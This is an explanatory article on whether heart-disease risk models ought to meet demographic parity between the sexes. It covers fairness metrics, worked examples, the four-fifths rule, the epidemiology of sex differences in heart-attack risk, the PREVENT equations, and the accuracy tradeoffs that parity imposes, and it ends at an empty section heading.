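# Demographic parity and sex as a predictor in heart-disease models

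## What does demographic parity ask of a heart-disease model?

Demographic parity is a fairness rule that requires a model to select the same share of every group, whether for a job interview or an appointment with a cardiologist. Doctors record heart disease at different rates in men and women, partly for biological reasons, so a model fitted to medical records will usually flag one sex more often than the other. Satisfying demographic parity then means changing the model, and people disagree about whether to do so.

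Sex is a protected attribute, a personal characteristic for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Strictly, sex is a biological category and gender is a social one. Medical records often have a single field for both, and researchers who use those records may call it either sex or gender.

### From a risk to a decision

A heart-disease model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, to estimate a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a disease now. Some diagnostic models use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate the chance that the patient has had a heart attack. A prognostic model estimates the chance that someone without the disease will develop it within a set period. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues,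 2025) gives the example of SCORE2, a European score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with separate versions for each sex and for four regions of Europe. An older American tool, the Pooled Cohort Equations, uses nine clinical measurements to estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease.

If a diagnostic model reports a heart attack and further tests rule one out, the diagnosis was wrong. But if a prognostic model gives a man a 10% ten-year risk and he stays healthy for those ten years, that isn't an error, since nine in ten such men should stay healthy. Researchers can judge a prognostic model only over many patients and after enough time has passed.

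To act on a predicted risk, a clinic needs a threshold at or above which it flags a patient for a test or treatment. In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2019) set the threshold at 7.5%, the figure US guidelines then used for prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol. The model therefore flags a patient at 7.6% but not one at 7.4%, although their risks are practically the same. A patient whose estimate is too low may have a heart attack that a drug would have prevented, and a patient whose estimate is too high may suffer side effects from a drug they did not need.

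### Parity on a small table

A hypothetical clinic has 100 women and 100 men as patients. Its model estimates each patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack as either 10% or 40%, and the clinic flags anyone at 20% or above. Ten years later, the clinic counts the heart attacks.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 40% risk (flagged) | 20 | 50 |
| Heart attacks among them | 8 | 20 |
| Patients at 10% risk (not flagged) | 80 | 50 |
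| Heart attacks among them | 8 | 5 |
| All patients | 100 | 100 |
| All heart attacks | 16 | 25 |

The clinic flagged 20% of the women and 50% of the men. Demographic parity for decisions requires those two shares to be equal:

P(flag | woman) = P(flag | man)

Here P(flag | woman) is the share of women whom the model flags. The parity gap is the difference between the rates for women and men. In the clinic it is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and exact parity would be 0. The disparate-impact ratio divides one rate by the other, which gives 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, and parity would be 1. The two measures can give different impressions. If a model flags 1% of women and 2% of men, the gap is only one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.5.

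The formula does not include whether patients have heart attacks. The clinic could reach parity by flagging 30 more women, 30 fewer men, or 15 more women and 15 fewer men, and it could choose them at random.

Parity for decisions also depends on the threshold. It holds if the clinic lowers the threshold to 5% and flags everybody, or raises it to 50% and flags nobody. Demographic parity for scores is stricter. It requires the whole distribution of predicted risks to be the same in both sexes, so that flag rates match at any threshold. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, write the two versions as Ŷ ⊥ A and f ⊥ A, meaning that the flag Ŷ or the score f is statistically independent of the group A. They measure violations of the score version with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that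 scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another. To give the clinic's women the same distribution as all 200 patients together, the predicted risks of 15 women in every hundred would have to rise by 30 percentage points, an average shift of 0.045 across all the women. The men need the same average shift downwards, so the total violation is 0.09.

Unlike demographic parity, the other criteria in common use all depend on which patients had heart attacks. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a risk of p%, about p% have the event. The clinic's model is exactly calibrated within each sex. Of the patients given a 40% risk, 8 of the 20 women and 20 of the 50 men had heart attacks, as did 8 of the 80 women and 5 of the 50 men given a 10% risk.

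Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. The model flags 8 of the 16 women with the disease (50%) and 20 of the 25 men with it (80%). The 8 women and 5 men it misses are false negatives. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in each group, so the model fails to meet it. Equalized odds requires both equal sensitivity and an equal false positive rate, which is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags. The model's false positive rates also differ, because it flags 12 of the 84 women without the disease (14%) and 30 of the 75 men without it (40%).

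A model can be perfectly calibrated for both sexes and fail every other criterion on the list. In the clinic, the base rate, the share of a group that has or develops the disease, is 16% for women and 25% for men. A reader learns little from the claim that a heart model is "unfair to women" without knowing which criterion it fails. Even the criterion's name may not be enough. Chakradeo and colleagues warn that authors use these terms loosely, and they advise clinicians to focus less on the label and more on what a paper compares between groups.

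### Outputs and inputs

People describe two different changes as making a model fair to the sexes. One is to remove sex from the inputs, which gives a sex-blind model. The other is to constrain the outputs, for example by requiring equal flag rates for men and women. Making one of these changes does not accomplish the other.

A model that doesn't use sex as an input can still violate demographic parity badly. Suppose the clinic's model uses smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, but not sex. If the men who come to the clinic smoke more than the women, the model will still flag men and women at different rates. A combination of its inputs may also reveal a patient's sex almost as well as recording it would.

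A model that uses sex as an input can still satisfy parity exactly. The crudest method is to set a lower threshold for women than for men and adjust the two until both groups are flagged at the same rate. The clinic has to know each patient's sex to apply the right threshold, so this method uses sex more openly than before.

A developer can also build the constraint into training. A model learns by adjusting its parameters to make some measure of error as small as possible, and the developer adds a penalty to that measure:

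prediction error + λ × violation of the fairness criterion

When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary one. As λ grows, training gives up more accuracy to reduce the violation. The formula doesn't change the list of inputs, and Pfohl and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper that the protected attribute can remain one of them. All of their 2019 heart-disease models had race, gender and age as inputs, including those the team trained to have equal error rates across those same groups.

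Demographic parity requires a heart-disease model to flag men and women at equal rates, and removing sex from the model's inputs does not guarantee that its outputs will meet this requirement.

### How an employment rule reached cardiology

Flag rates in real data almost never match exactly, so people who audit models for parity need a tolerance. They usually use a disparate-impact ratio of 0.8, which comes from American employment law. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), Civil Service Commission, Department of Labor and Department of Justice jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which contain a "four-fifths rule" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies will generally regard that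 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires half of its male applicants would need to hire at least 40% of its female applicants to satisfy the rule. The invented clinic flags 50 men, so it would need to flag at least 40 women, but it flags 20.

Under the guidelines, a low ratio leads to an inquiry, in which the employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Much of the guidelines is about how to show this. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law comes down to whether any given screening device measures what the job requires.

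The rule's future is uncertain. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. Final action was projected for November and would take effect in January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

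Equal rates appeal in hiring because nearly every applicant wants the job, there are fewer jobs than applicants, and an employer's idea of merit may carry old prejudices. A large gap between groups is therefore suspicious in itself. Something similar can hold in medicine, and Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that a breach of parity can imply an uneven allocation between groups. The clinic's flag would be much like a job offer if it meant a place on a scarce prevention programme that would help anybody. A statin prescription is less like one, because it does most good to patients at high risk and exposes everyone who takes it to side effects. A patient at low risk may lose nothing by going without.

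Cardiology researchers have adopted the 0.8 threshold anyway, mostly without the second step, in which the employer can respond. In *FairHealth*, Yesmin (2026) presents a free software library for building and auditing health models. One of its motivating examples is a neural network that detects heart attacks from ECGs, tested on 4,367 records from the public PTB-XL collection. The network's disparate-impact ratio between the sexes was 0.23, meaning it flagged one sex at less than a quarter of the other's rate. Yesmin compares this with an equitable threshold of 0.80, citing a 2015 computer-science paper by Feldman and colleagues that turned the four-fifths rule into a test for algorithms.

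Yesmin then reports the effect of adversarial debiasing. A second network learns to predict the patient's sex from the first network's internal representation of the ECG, while training pushes the first network towards representations that make this prediction fail. The ratio rose to 0.71, a large change but still short of 0.80. The AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, was 0.8472. The paper does not report how many women and how many men in the sample had heart attacks, or the network's sensitivity in each sex. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether 0.23 came from missed heart attacks in one sex, which would be a serious fault in the network, or from fewer heart attacks in that sex, which might be no fault at all.

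Ahmad, Ben Ammar and Ibrahim (2026), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, review 79 studies and give 0.8 to 1.25 as the "commonly accepted" range for the ratio. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8, so the result is the same whichever sex is in the numerator. They also use the range in an index of trustworthiness. In the simplest version of the index, a model gets one of four points if its ratio is within the range. The invented clinic's model would not get that point, although the risks it predicts are correct for both women and men.

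Ahmad and colleagues call the index exploratory and have not tested it. They accept that a model may be statistically fair by gender when it identifies arrhythmias but unfair when it predicts heart failure, because the disease differs biologically. They also criticize most of the papers they reviewed for relying on a single fairness measure, such as this ratio. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with a fixed pass mark for every heart condition.

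Pfohl and colleagues considered demographic parity for this use in their 2019 paper and rejected it, calling it "of limited use for clinical risk prediction". They argued that parity may stop a model from using clinical features related to both the protected attribute and the disease, which would make its predictions worse for every group. They chose equalized odds instead, because it does not necessarily rule out the best available predictor when the attribute and the disease really are related.

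Their own data show how easily an accurate model could fail the 0.8 test. Among about 250,000 patients in Stanford's hospital records, 1.16% of the women and 1.67% of the men had a recorded heart attack, stroke or coronary death during follow-up. A model with perfect foresight that flagged exactly those patients would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds. But it would fail the 0.8 test because its disparate-impact ratio would be 1.16 / 1.67, or 0.69, even though the two rates differ by only half a percentage point. This calculation assumes that the records are right. If doctors miss these events more often in women than in men, the true ratio is closer to 1.

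## How does sex affect heart-disease risk, and is it a cause?

Men have more recorded heart disease than women, but the gap depends on the disease and the patients' ages. Coronary heart disease, in which fatty deposits (plaques) narrow the arteries that supply the heart, kills American men at twice the rate of American women. The American Heart Association's *Females & Cardiovascular Diseases in the United States* (2026) reports age-adjusted death rates for 2023 of 113.5 per 100,000 men and 56.8 per 100,000 women. For heart attacks alone, the rates were 29.5 and 15.4. But stroke killed men and women at nearly the same rate, 39.3 and 38.1 per 100,000.

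Angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed coronary arteries, is also nearly as common in women as in men. HCPLive (2007) reports on a study of Finnish registers in which 2.03% of men and 1.89% of women developed it each year. The age-standardized rate for men was 1.07 times the rate for women.

The outcome a developer chooses to predict therefore partly determines whether the model meets demographic parity. Without any constraint, a model that predicts angina or stroke deaths may flag men and women at similar rates, but one that predicts heart attacks probably won't.

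### How the gap changes with age

Some of the best figures on age come from Tromsø, in northern Norway, where researchers have surveyed residents every six or seven years since 1974 and linked the answers to hospital and death records. Albrektsen, Wilsgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in the diabetes-related risk of incident myocardial infarction*, followed 42,907 participants, of whom 3,942 had a first heart attack. The table gives heart-attack rates for participants without diabetes, the great majority. A rate of 10 means 10 heart attacks among 10,000 people followed for a year.

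| Age | Women | Men | Men ÷ women | Men − women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 11 |
| 50–54 | 8.1 | 43.3 | 5.3 | 35 |
| 60–64 | 22.7 | 82.5 | 3.6 | 60 |
| 70–74 | 63.7 | 118.9 | 1.9 | 55 |
| 80–84 | 160.1 | 268.1 | 1.7 | 108 |
| 90–94 | 296.6 | 344.7 | 1.2 | 48 |

People often say that women "catch up" after menopause. The ratio does fall at every step. But the difference between the rates is three times as large in the early eighties as in the early fifties, because heart attacks have become so much more common in both sexes. (The last row rests on only 27 heart attacks in men.)

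Women also reach a given level of risk later than men. Women aged 60 to 64 had a slightly lower rate than men aged 45 to 49, a lag of about fifteen years. The lag shrank to a little over five years by women's early eighties. According to the American Heart Association, the average age at a first heart attack in the United States was 72.0 for women and 65.6 for men in data from 2005 to 2014.

A single figure for the gap can therefore mislead anyone auditing a model. In Tromsø, even a model that predicted every heart attack in the coming year would have a disparate-impact ratio of about 0.2 for patients in their early fifties and 0.6 for patients in their early eighties.

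The gap is similar in other populations. In *Sex differences in risk factors for myocardial infarction*, Millett, Peters and Woodward (2018) followed about 472,000 British volunteers with an average age of 56. The men had 24.35 heart attacks per 10,000 person-years and the women had 7.76, a ratio of about three.

### What smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol explain

Men might have more heart attacks simply because they smoke more and have worse cholesterol. In the United States, 13.1% of men and 10.1% of women smoke. The sexes differ more in HDL cholesterol, with 21.7% of men and 6.8% of women below 40 mg/dL. HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks.

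Albrektsen's group tested this explanation in an earlier analysis of 33,997 Tromsø residents, summarized in the Physicians' Academy for Cardiovascular Education's *Gender difference in MI risk cannot be explained by established CHD risk* (2016). (MI is myocardial infarction, or heart attack, and CHD is coronary heart disease.) After adjustment for age and year of birth, men had heart attacks at 2.72 times the rate of women. The researchers then also adjusted for cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking, which amounts to comparing men and women with similar levels of each, and men's rate was still 2.07 times that of women.

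| Age | Men ÷ women, adjusted for age | Also adjusted for risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| 35–54 | 6.78 | 3.64 |
| 55–74 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| 75–94 | 1.83 | 1.66 |

The researchers estimated that the risk factors explained 27% of the gap, because their model uses the logarithm of the ratio, which fell from 1.00 to 0.73. Men's excess risk fell from 172% to 107%, so 38% is also a fair estimate. HDL cholesterol made the largest difference, while blood pressure and smoking each accounted for about 6%.

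In a Finnish cohort of 14,786 people aged 25 to 64, risk factors explained a larger share of the difference in coronary risk between men and women: nearly half, mainly through HDL cholesterol and smoking. The Finns were younger on average, and the researchers also took account of diabetes and body mass index. At least half of the difference remained unexplained in both countries.

The gap also persists among people who lack a major risk factor such as smoking or high blood pressure. In *Data on gender contrasts in the risk of incident myocardial infarction*, Albrektsen, Heuch and colleagues (2017) found that among nonsmokers aged 35 to 54, men had 4.57 times the heart-attack rate of women. Among people of that age with systolic blood pressure below 120, the ratio was 4.67.

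The remaining sex difference can't all be attributed to biology. A questionnaire on daily smoking may not distinguish five cigarettes a day from forty, and no survey measures everything about a person's work, diet or medical care. The part that HDL explains is also uncertain. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so low HDL may be a sign of another problem rather than the cause of the damage.

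### The biological explanations

The oldest explanation is oestrogen, which lowers LDL cholesterol (the kind that builds plaques) and helps arteries relax. Heart attacks are rare in women before menopause, when the ovaries stop making most of their oestrogen.

In Tromsø, women's heart-attack rates rose smoothly through the years around menopause, without the jump that might be expected if menopause ended a protective effect. The American College of Cardiology's *Gender Gap in Risk of Incident Myocardial Infarction* (2016) reports the investigators' conclusion that changes in female hormones were unlikely to affect the risk. The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it looks because plaques grow over decades, so losing a protective hormone at 51 might not produce a visible jump at 52, or even at 60.

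Women who chose to take hormones after menopause had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't, and by the 1990s many doctors prescribed them partly for that reason. Randomized trials then tested the benefit more rigorously. The Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study gave hormones or a placebo to 2,763 women who already had coronary disease. After about four years, the two groups had almost the same number of heart attacks and coronary deaths. The Women's Health Initiative then tested oestrogen with a progestin in more than 16,000 generally healthy women. That trial ended early, in 2002, after more breast cancer and somewhat more heart attacks occurred among the women on hormones. In a companion trial of nearly 11,000 women who had had a hysterectomy, oestrogen alone made no clear difference to heart attacks. The women who chose hormones probably had fewer heart attacks because they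 were healthier to begin with.

Defenders of the oestrogen theory argue that women in the Women's Health Initiative were treated too late. They were 63 on average, and many would already have had plaques. Results for the youngest participants look better, and in a later trial oestrogen slowed the thickening of neck arteries only in women who started within six years of menopause. But artery thickening is only an indirect measure of heart-attack risk, and no trial has enrolled enough recently menopausal women to settle the question. A trial of oestrogen pills in older women also can't show how their own oestrogen affected them when they were younger.

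Early removal of both ovaries cuts off oestrogen abruptly, so it comes closer to a natural experiment. In several long-running cohorts, women who had this operation well before the usual age of menopause, and took no hormones afterwards, had more heart disease than other women, which fits the theory that oestrogen protects against it. However, women who need the operation may also differ in weight, smoking or general health, which could explain some of the difference. Studies of early natural menopause have a similar problem, since smoking brings menopause forward and also damages arteries.

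The evidence that testosterone raises men's risk is weaker. Testosterone lowers HDL, which could explain why men have less of it. But if testosterone were the main cause of men's higher risk, men with low levels should have less heart disease, and doctors see signs of the opposite. Sánchez-Calavera (2026) lists low testosterone and androgen deprivation therapy, a prostate-cancer treatment that suppresses the hormone, among the warning signs for cardiovascular disease in men. Illness can lower testosterone, so this doesn't prove that the hormone protects men. A trial in about 5,200 men with low testosterone found no more heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with a testosterone gel than with a placebo. But the gel raised low levels to normal, so the trial could not test whether normal male levels are riskier than female ones.

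Evidence on the sex chromosomes comes mostly from animals. Geneticists can breed mice whose chromosomes don't match their ovaries or testes, which lets them compare XX and XY animals with the same hormones. In these experiments, the XX mice developed more plaque. If the same were true of people, women's chromosomes would raise their risk, and something else would have to outweigh that effect.

Women tend to have less plaque than men of the same age. Their heart attacks are more likely than men's to begin with erosion of a plaque's surface, and less likely to begin with a rupture. Pathologists have observed these differences repeatedly, but the observations don't explain why they occur.

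Biology very probably contributes to the sex gap in heart-disease risk, given that the gap appears early and much of it remains after adjustment. The evidence for any single mechanism is not strong enough to explain the gap.

### Risk factors that act differently in women and men

Sex can also change how much harm another risk factor does, such as smoking. Among Tromsø residents aged 55 to 74, women who smoked daily had 2.74 times the heart-attack rate of women who didn't smoke, while the ratio for men was 1.91. From age 75, the ratios were 1.78 for women and 1.08 for men. Albrektsen and colleagues could not quite rule out chance as the explanation for these differences between the sexes, because the p-values were 0.057 and 0.067, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

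The evidence is firmer for blood pressure. In the 55 to 74 age group, an extra 20 points of systolic pressure raised the rate by 41% in women and 21% in men (p = 0.007). As a result, men's rate was 3.20 times women's among people with low blood pressure and 1.70 times among people with the highest.

The 2026 Tromsø paper casts some doubt on many researchers' reports that diabetes harms women more than men. Diabetes multiplied the heart-attack rate by 2.26 in women and 1.84 in men, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment for blood lipids, blood pressure, weight and smoking, the figures were 1.72 and 1.67. Women with diabetes had developed worse blood pressure, which accounted for much of the apparent difference. Albrektsen and colleagues also found that from about age 55, women with diabetes had roughly the same risk as men without it. Men with diabetes had a higher risk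 still, so women kept an advantage among people with diabetes.

Some predictors exist in only one sex. Pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, is a warning sign of heart disease decades later. The American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* lists it with gestational diabetes, preterm delivery, polycystic ovary syndrome and menopause before 45 as markers that doctors should ask about. Sánchez-Calavera lists separate markers for men, including persistent erectile dysfunction. Markers like these would let a sex-blind model infer a patient's sex, since patients with a history of pre-eclampsia are rarely recorded as male.

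### In what sense is sex a cause?

Saying that smoking causes heart attacks means that fewer people would have them if smokers quit. The equivalent claim about sex is harder to interpret, because nobody can assign people to a sex at random. The statistician Paul Holland argued that there is "no causation without manipulation". On his view, sex is an attribute that predicts heart disease but does not cause it.

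A more useful answer for medicine is to treat sex as a bundle. It includes chromosomes, hormones and organs, and it also affects how other people treat someone from birth. Researchers can study many of these parts separately, and doctors can change some of them. "Sex causes heart disease" is then shorthand for the claim that one or more of the parts does. A diagram of the possible causes has three routes from sex to a diagnosis in the medical record:

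- Biology: sex → hormones, chromosomes and pregnancy → disease → recorded disease
- Social life and behaviour: sex → upbringing, work, smoking and diet → disease → recorded disease
- Medical care: sex → doctors' suspicions, tests and referrals → recorded disease

Biology and social life affect the medical record by changing the disease itself. Medical care can change the record without changing the disease, for example if doctors miss heart attacks in women. It can also change the disease, since a patient who never gets a statin is more likely to develop heart disease later. The AlphaGalileo release *Special issue highlights research advancing women's heart disease and stroke care* reports that women are likely to face delays in care during cardiac events.

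The biological and social routes also overlap, because cholesterol depends on both hormones and diet. Adjusting for cholesterol in the Tromsø study therefore blocked part of each. The ratio of 2.72 estimates the combined effect of all the routes, while 2.07 estimates what remains after some of them are blocked and doesn't isolate the effect of biology.

The gap between men and women has narrowed over time, which suggests that biology isn't its only cause. In *Gender differences in trends of acute myocardial infarction events*, Lundblad, Holmgren and colleagues (2008) counted heart attacks among people aged 25 to 64 in northern Sweden. In 1985 there were 5.5 heart attacks in men for every one in women, and by 2004 there were three for every one. Hormones and chromosomes can't have changed that much in twenty years. Better diagnosis of women could produce the same trend, but the researchers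 checked every heart attack against a fixed protocol, so better diagnosis is less likely to be the whole explanation.

Demographic parity requires a developer to remove any difference in flag rates between men and women, whether it comes from hormones, smoking or missed diagnoses. An accurate model should keep a difference that comes from real disease, including disease with a social cause, because those patients need treatment too. A difference that comes only from what doctors recorded is an error in the data.

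### How PREVENT uses sex

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations openly use sex to estimate the ten-year and thirty-year risk of cardiovascular disease in adults who don't yet have it. Their developers fitted them to data from about 3.3 million American adults and checked them on another 3.3 million. The older Pooled Cohort Equations had separate versions by sex and race, according to the Association's *PREVENT FAQs*. PREVENT keeps the separate versions for women and men but has no race term, which, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), would not have improved its predictions.

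Since March 2026, American guidelines have used the PREVENT estimate of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (heart attacks and strokes, fatal or not) to decide who should get a statin. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarize the four bands:

| Ten-year risk | Band | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | Low | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some people with high LDL or high thirty-year risk |
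| 3% to under 5% | Borderline | Consider a statin after discussion with the patient |
| 5% to under 10% | Intermediate | Start a statin |
| 10% or more | High | Start a high-intensity statin |

These thresholds are lower than the old 7.5%, partly because PREVENT's estimates are lower. They are generally 40% to 50% below those of the Pooled Cohort Equations for the same patient, according to MDCalc, a medical calculator website. The bands are the same for both sexes, so sex affects a patient's band only through the estimate.

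MDCalc also publishes the coefficients, so anyone can compare a woman and a man who are otherwise identical. Suppose both are 65, with total cholesterol of 200 mg/dL, HDL of 50, systolic blood pressure of 130 and a normal estimated kidney filtration rate of 90. Neither smokes, has diabetes or takes drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. Each equation adds up a score, x, and converts it to a risk with the formula eˣ / (1 + eˣ). The blood pressure and filtration rate here are the equations' reference values, so they add nothing to x.

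| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Starting constant | −3.820 | −3.501 |
| Age 65 | +0.720 | +0.710 |
| Cholesterol | +0.026 | +0.054 |
| Score, x | −3.074 | −2.737 |
| Ten-year risk | 4.4% | 6.1% |

The woman is in the borderline band, where her doctor should discuss a statin with her. The man is in the intermediate band, where the advice is to start one. Nearly all of the difference comes from the starting constants. If only their ages changed, he would have crossed the 5% line at about 62, and she would cross it at about 67.

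*Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lag with a broader version of PREVENT that includes heart failure. A man with average risk factors reached a risk of 7.5% at 63, and a woman at 68. American guidelines use this threshold in decisions about blood-pressure drugs.

The man's risk in the worked example is 1.4 times the woman's, well below the twofold gap in Tromsø, partly because the estimate includes strokes. PREVENT's separate equation for coronary disease gives the same woman a risk of 2.2% and the same man 3.4%, a ratio of 1.6. Its stroke equation gives them risks of 2.4% and 3.0%, a ratio of 1.3.

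Separate equations also let other risk factors have different effects in women and men. If both patients had diabetes, her risk would rise by three quarters, from 4.4% to 7.7%, and his by about three fifths, from 6.1% to 9.8%. A single equation that only added a fixed amount for being male could not reproduce this difference.

The PREVENT equations work about equally well for both sexes. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, the paper that introduced them, reports a calibration slope for overall cardiovascular risk of 1.03 in women and 0.94 in men, where 1 means that observed risk rises exactly in step with predicted risk.

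Pre-eclampsia and the other reproductive markers are not inputs to the risk calculation. Doctors consider them afterwards, mainly for patients in the borderline band. The 65-year-old woman's 4.4% risk does not settle whether she should start a statin, but if she had had pre-eclampsia, that could be a reason to start one.

### What the sex field stands for

A calculator selects between the equations using one entry, male or female. The meaning of that entry isn't always clear. One software version of PREVENT, *ascvd_10y_prevent*, labels it "patient gender". Depending on the clinic, the field in a medical record may hold the sex on a birth certificate or current identity document, or the patient's own answer on a form.

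For most people these all match, so the sex field is a usable proxy for hormones, organs and social experience, but it is a crude one. For example, it has the same entry for a 45-year-old woman whose ovaries were removed ten years ago as for a woman of the same age who still has periods.

In transgender patients on hormones, the biological traits grouped under "sex" may not all match. A trans woman who takes oestrogen and suppresses her testosterone may have XY chromosomes, a hormone profile closer to other women's, and decades of earlier exposure to testosterone. Treatment can change her cholesterol and blood pressure, and the PREVENT equations account for those changes because both are inputs. But most of the difference between the two equations is in their constants, and nobody knows which constant would predict her risk more accurately.

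Studies suggest that trans women on oestrogen have more blood clots than other women, and probably more heart attacks. It is uncertain whether their heart-attack risk differs from that of men and other women with the same risk factors. The evidence is limited because the cohorts are small and mostly young, so they contain few heart attacks, and some include patients who took older forms of oestrogen that doctors now avoid. There is even less evidence on trans men who take testosterone.

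The choice of equation can affect treatment. A 65-year-old trans woman with the inputs in the worked example would have a risk of 4.4% by one equation and 6.1% by the other, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold for starting a statin. Her doctor could run both and treat the results as a rough range, though no data show that her true risk lies between them. A scan for calcium in the coronary arteries may be more informative because it measures the state of her arteries directly. The guideline already recommends one when a treatment decision is uncertain.

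## What does parity cost in accuracy when the sexes differ in risk?

If heart attacks are more common in men than in women, a risk model calibrated within each sex cannot give both sexes the same distribution of scores, because the average score for each sex must equal that sex's heart attack rate.

If a model is calibrated for women, the share who have heart attacks matches the score at every level, so the average score of all women equals their base rate. The same reasoning applies to men:

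average score of women = base rate of women

average score of men = base rate of men

Under parity of scores, men and women have the same distribution of scores and therefore the same average score. If the model is also calibrated within each sex, each sex's average score equals its base rate of heart disease, so the base rates must be equal too. If the base rates differ, the developer has to give up either calibration or parity.

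In the hypothetical clinic, 20 women had a score of 40% and 80 had a score of 10%, so the women's average score was 16%, equal to their base rate. The men's average score also equaled their base rate, 25%. If both sexes had the same distribution of scores, they would have the same average, which could not match both base rates.

Better data would not bring the sexes' average risks closer together. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that the average of a group's true risks equals its base rate whichever predictors the developer uses. Adding a scan of the coronary arteries to the model would move patients' scores towards 0% or 100% but would not change either sex's average.

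Equal base rates don't guarantee parity either. Suppose every woman has a risk of 10%, while half the men have a risk of 5% and the other half 15%. Both sexes average 10%, but a threshold of 12% flags half the men and no women. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect in two simulated populations with equal average risk but different spreads.

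A developer who insists on parity of scores can still look for the most accurate scores that satisfy it. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives them for two standard error measures, squared error and cross-entropy. The developer ranks patients within their own sex, then scores each one by averaging the men's risk and the women's risk at that rank, weighting each sex by its share of the patients. Many patients in the clinic have the same risk, so it would have to break ties at random. The top 20% of each sex then keep a score of 40%, and the bottom half keep 10%. The remaining 30 women have a risk of 10% and the remaining 30 men have a risk of 40%, but all 60 get a score of 25%, which is too high for the women and too low for the men.

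### A minimum error rate under parity

Parity of decisions also limits accuracy. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a model satisfies demographic parity, its error rates for the two sexes add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The error rate for each sex is the share of patients of that sex whom the model classifies wrongly, either by missing their disease or by flagging them needlessly.

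The proof is short. Let q be the share of patients flagged, which under parity is the same in both sexes.

1. Within one sex, the flag rate can differ from the base rate only because of errors. If 50 men in 100 have the disease and the model flags 30 men, it has missed at least 20. So the men's error rate is at least the distance between their base rate and q, and the women's error rate is at least the distance between theirs and q.
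2. The distance between the two base rates can't be greater than the distance from one of them to q plus the distance from q to the other.
3. The two error rates therefore add up to at least the distance between the base rates.

Therefore, with any algorithm, at least one sex has an error rate of half the difference or more.

The Cleveland heart-disease dataset, a small public dataset that researchers often use to test diagnostic models, shows how large this minimum can be. It covers 303 patients whom doctors had referred for an X-ray of the coronary arteries. The X-rays showed disease in 114 of the 206 men (55%) and 25 of the 97 women (26%). The difference is 29.6 percentage points, so under parity at least one sex must have an error rate of 14.8% or more.

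Even a developer who knew every diagnosis in advance would have to misclassify some patients to achieve parity. Flagging 26% of each sex would classify every woman correctly but miss 61 of the 114 men with disease. Flagging 55% of each would identify every man with disease but also flag 29 women without it. Flagging about 41% of each would produce an error rate of about 15% in both sexes.

The 15% figure doesn't measure the accuracy lost to parity, because ordinary models already misclassify roughly 15% to 20% of the Cleveland patients and might satisfy parity without making more errors. The theorem rules out a very accurate model that satisfies parity, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy a mediocre model would lose.

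Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on American census records to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31% of the men and 11% of the women. Under parity, the error rates for men and women would therefore add up to at least about 0.20, but they already added up to 0.275 without any fairness constraint. Zhao and Gordon then applied adversarial debiasing, the method Yesmin used on ECGs, at increasing strengths.

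| Strength of debiasing | Parity gap | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 15.7% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 16.6% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 20.1% |

Closing most of the gap lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Enforcing parity ten times more strongly after that barely reduced the gap further and lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points. This result comes from a single non-medical dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that every step towards parity reduces accuracy by the same amount.

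Zhao and Gordon also prove that under approximate parity, the minimum shrinks by the size of the remaining gap in flagging rates. If a model flagged 50% of the Cleveland men and 40% of the women, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule, the minimum would fall from 29.6 points to 19.6. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that equalized odds has no such minimum, although it conflicts with calibration.

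### Why error rates are the wrong measure for ten-year risk

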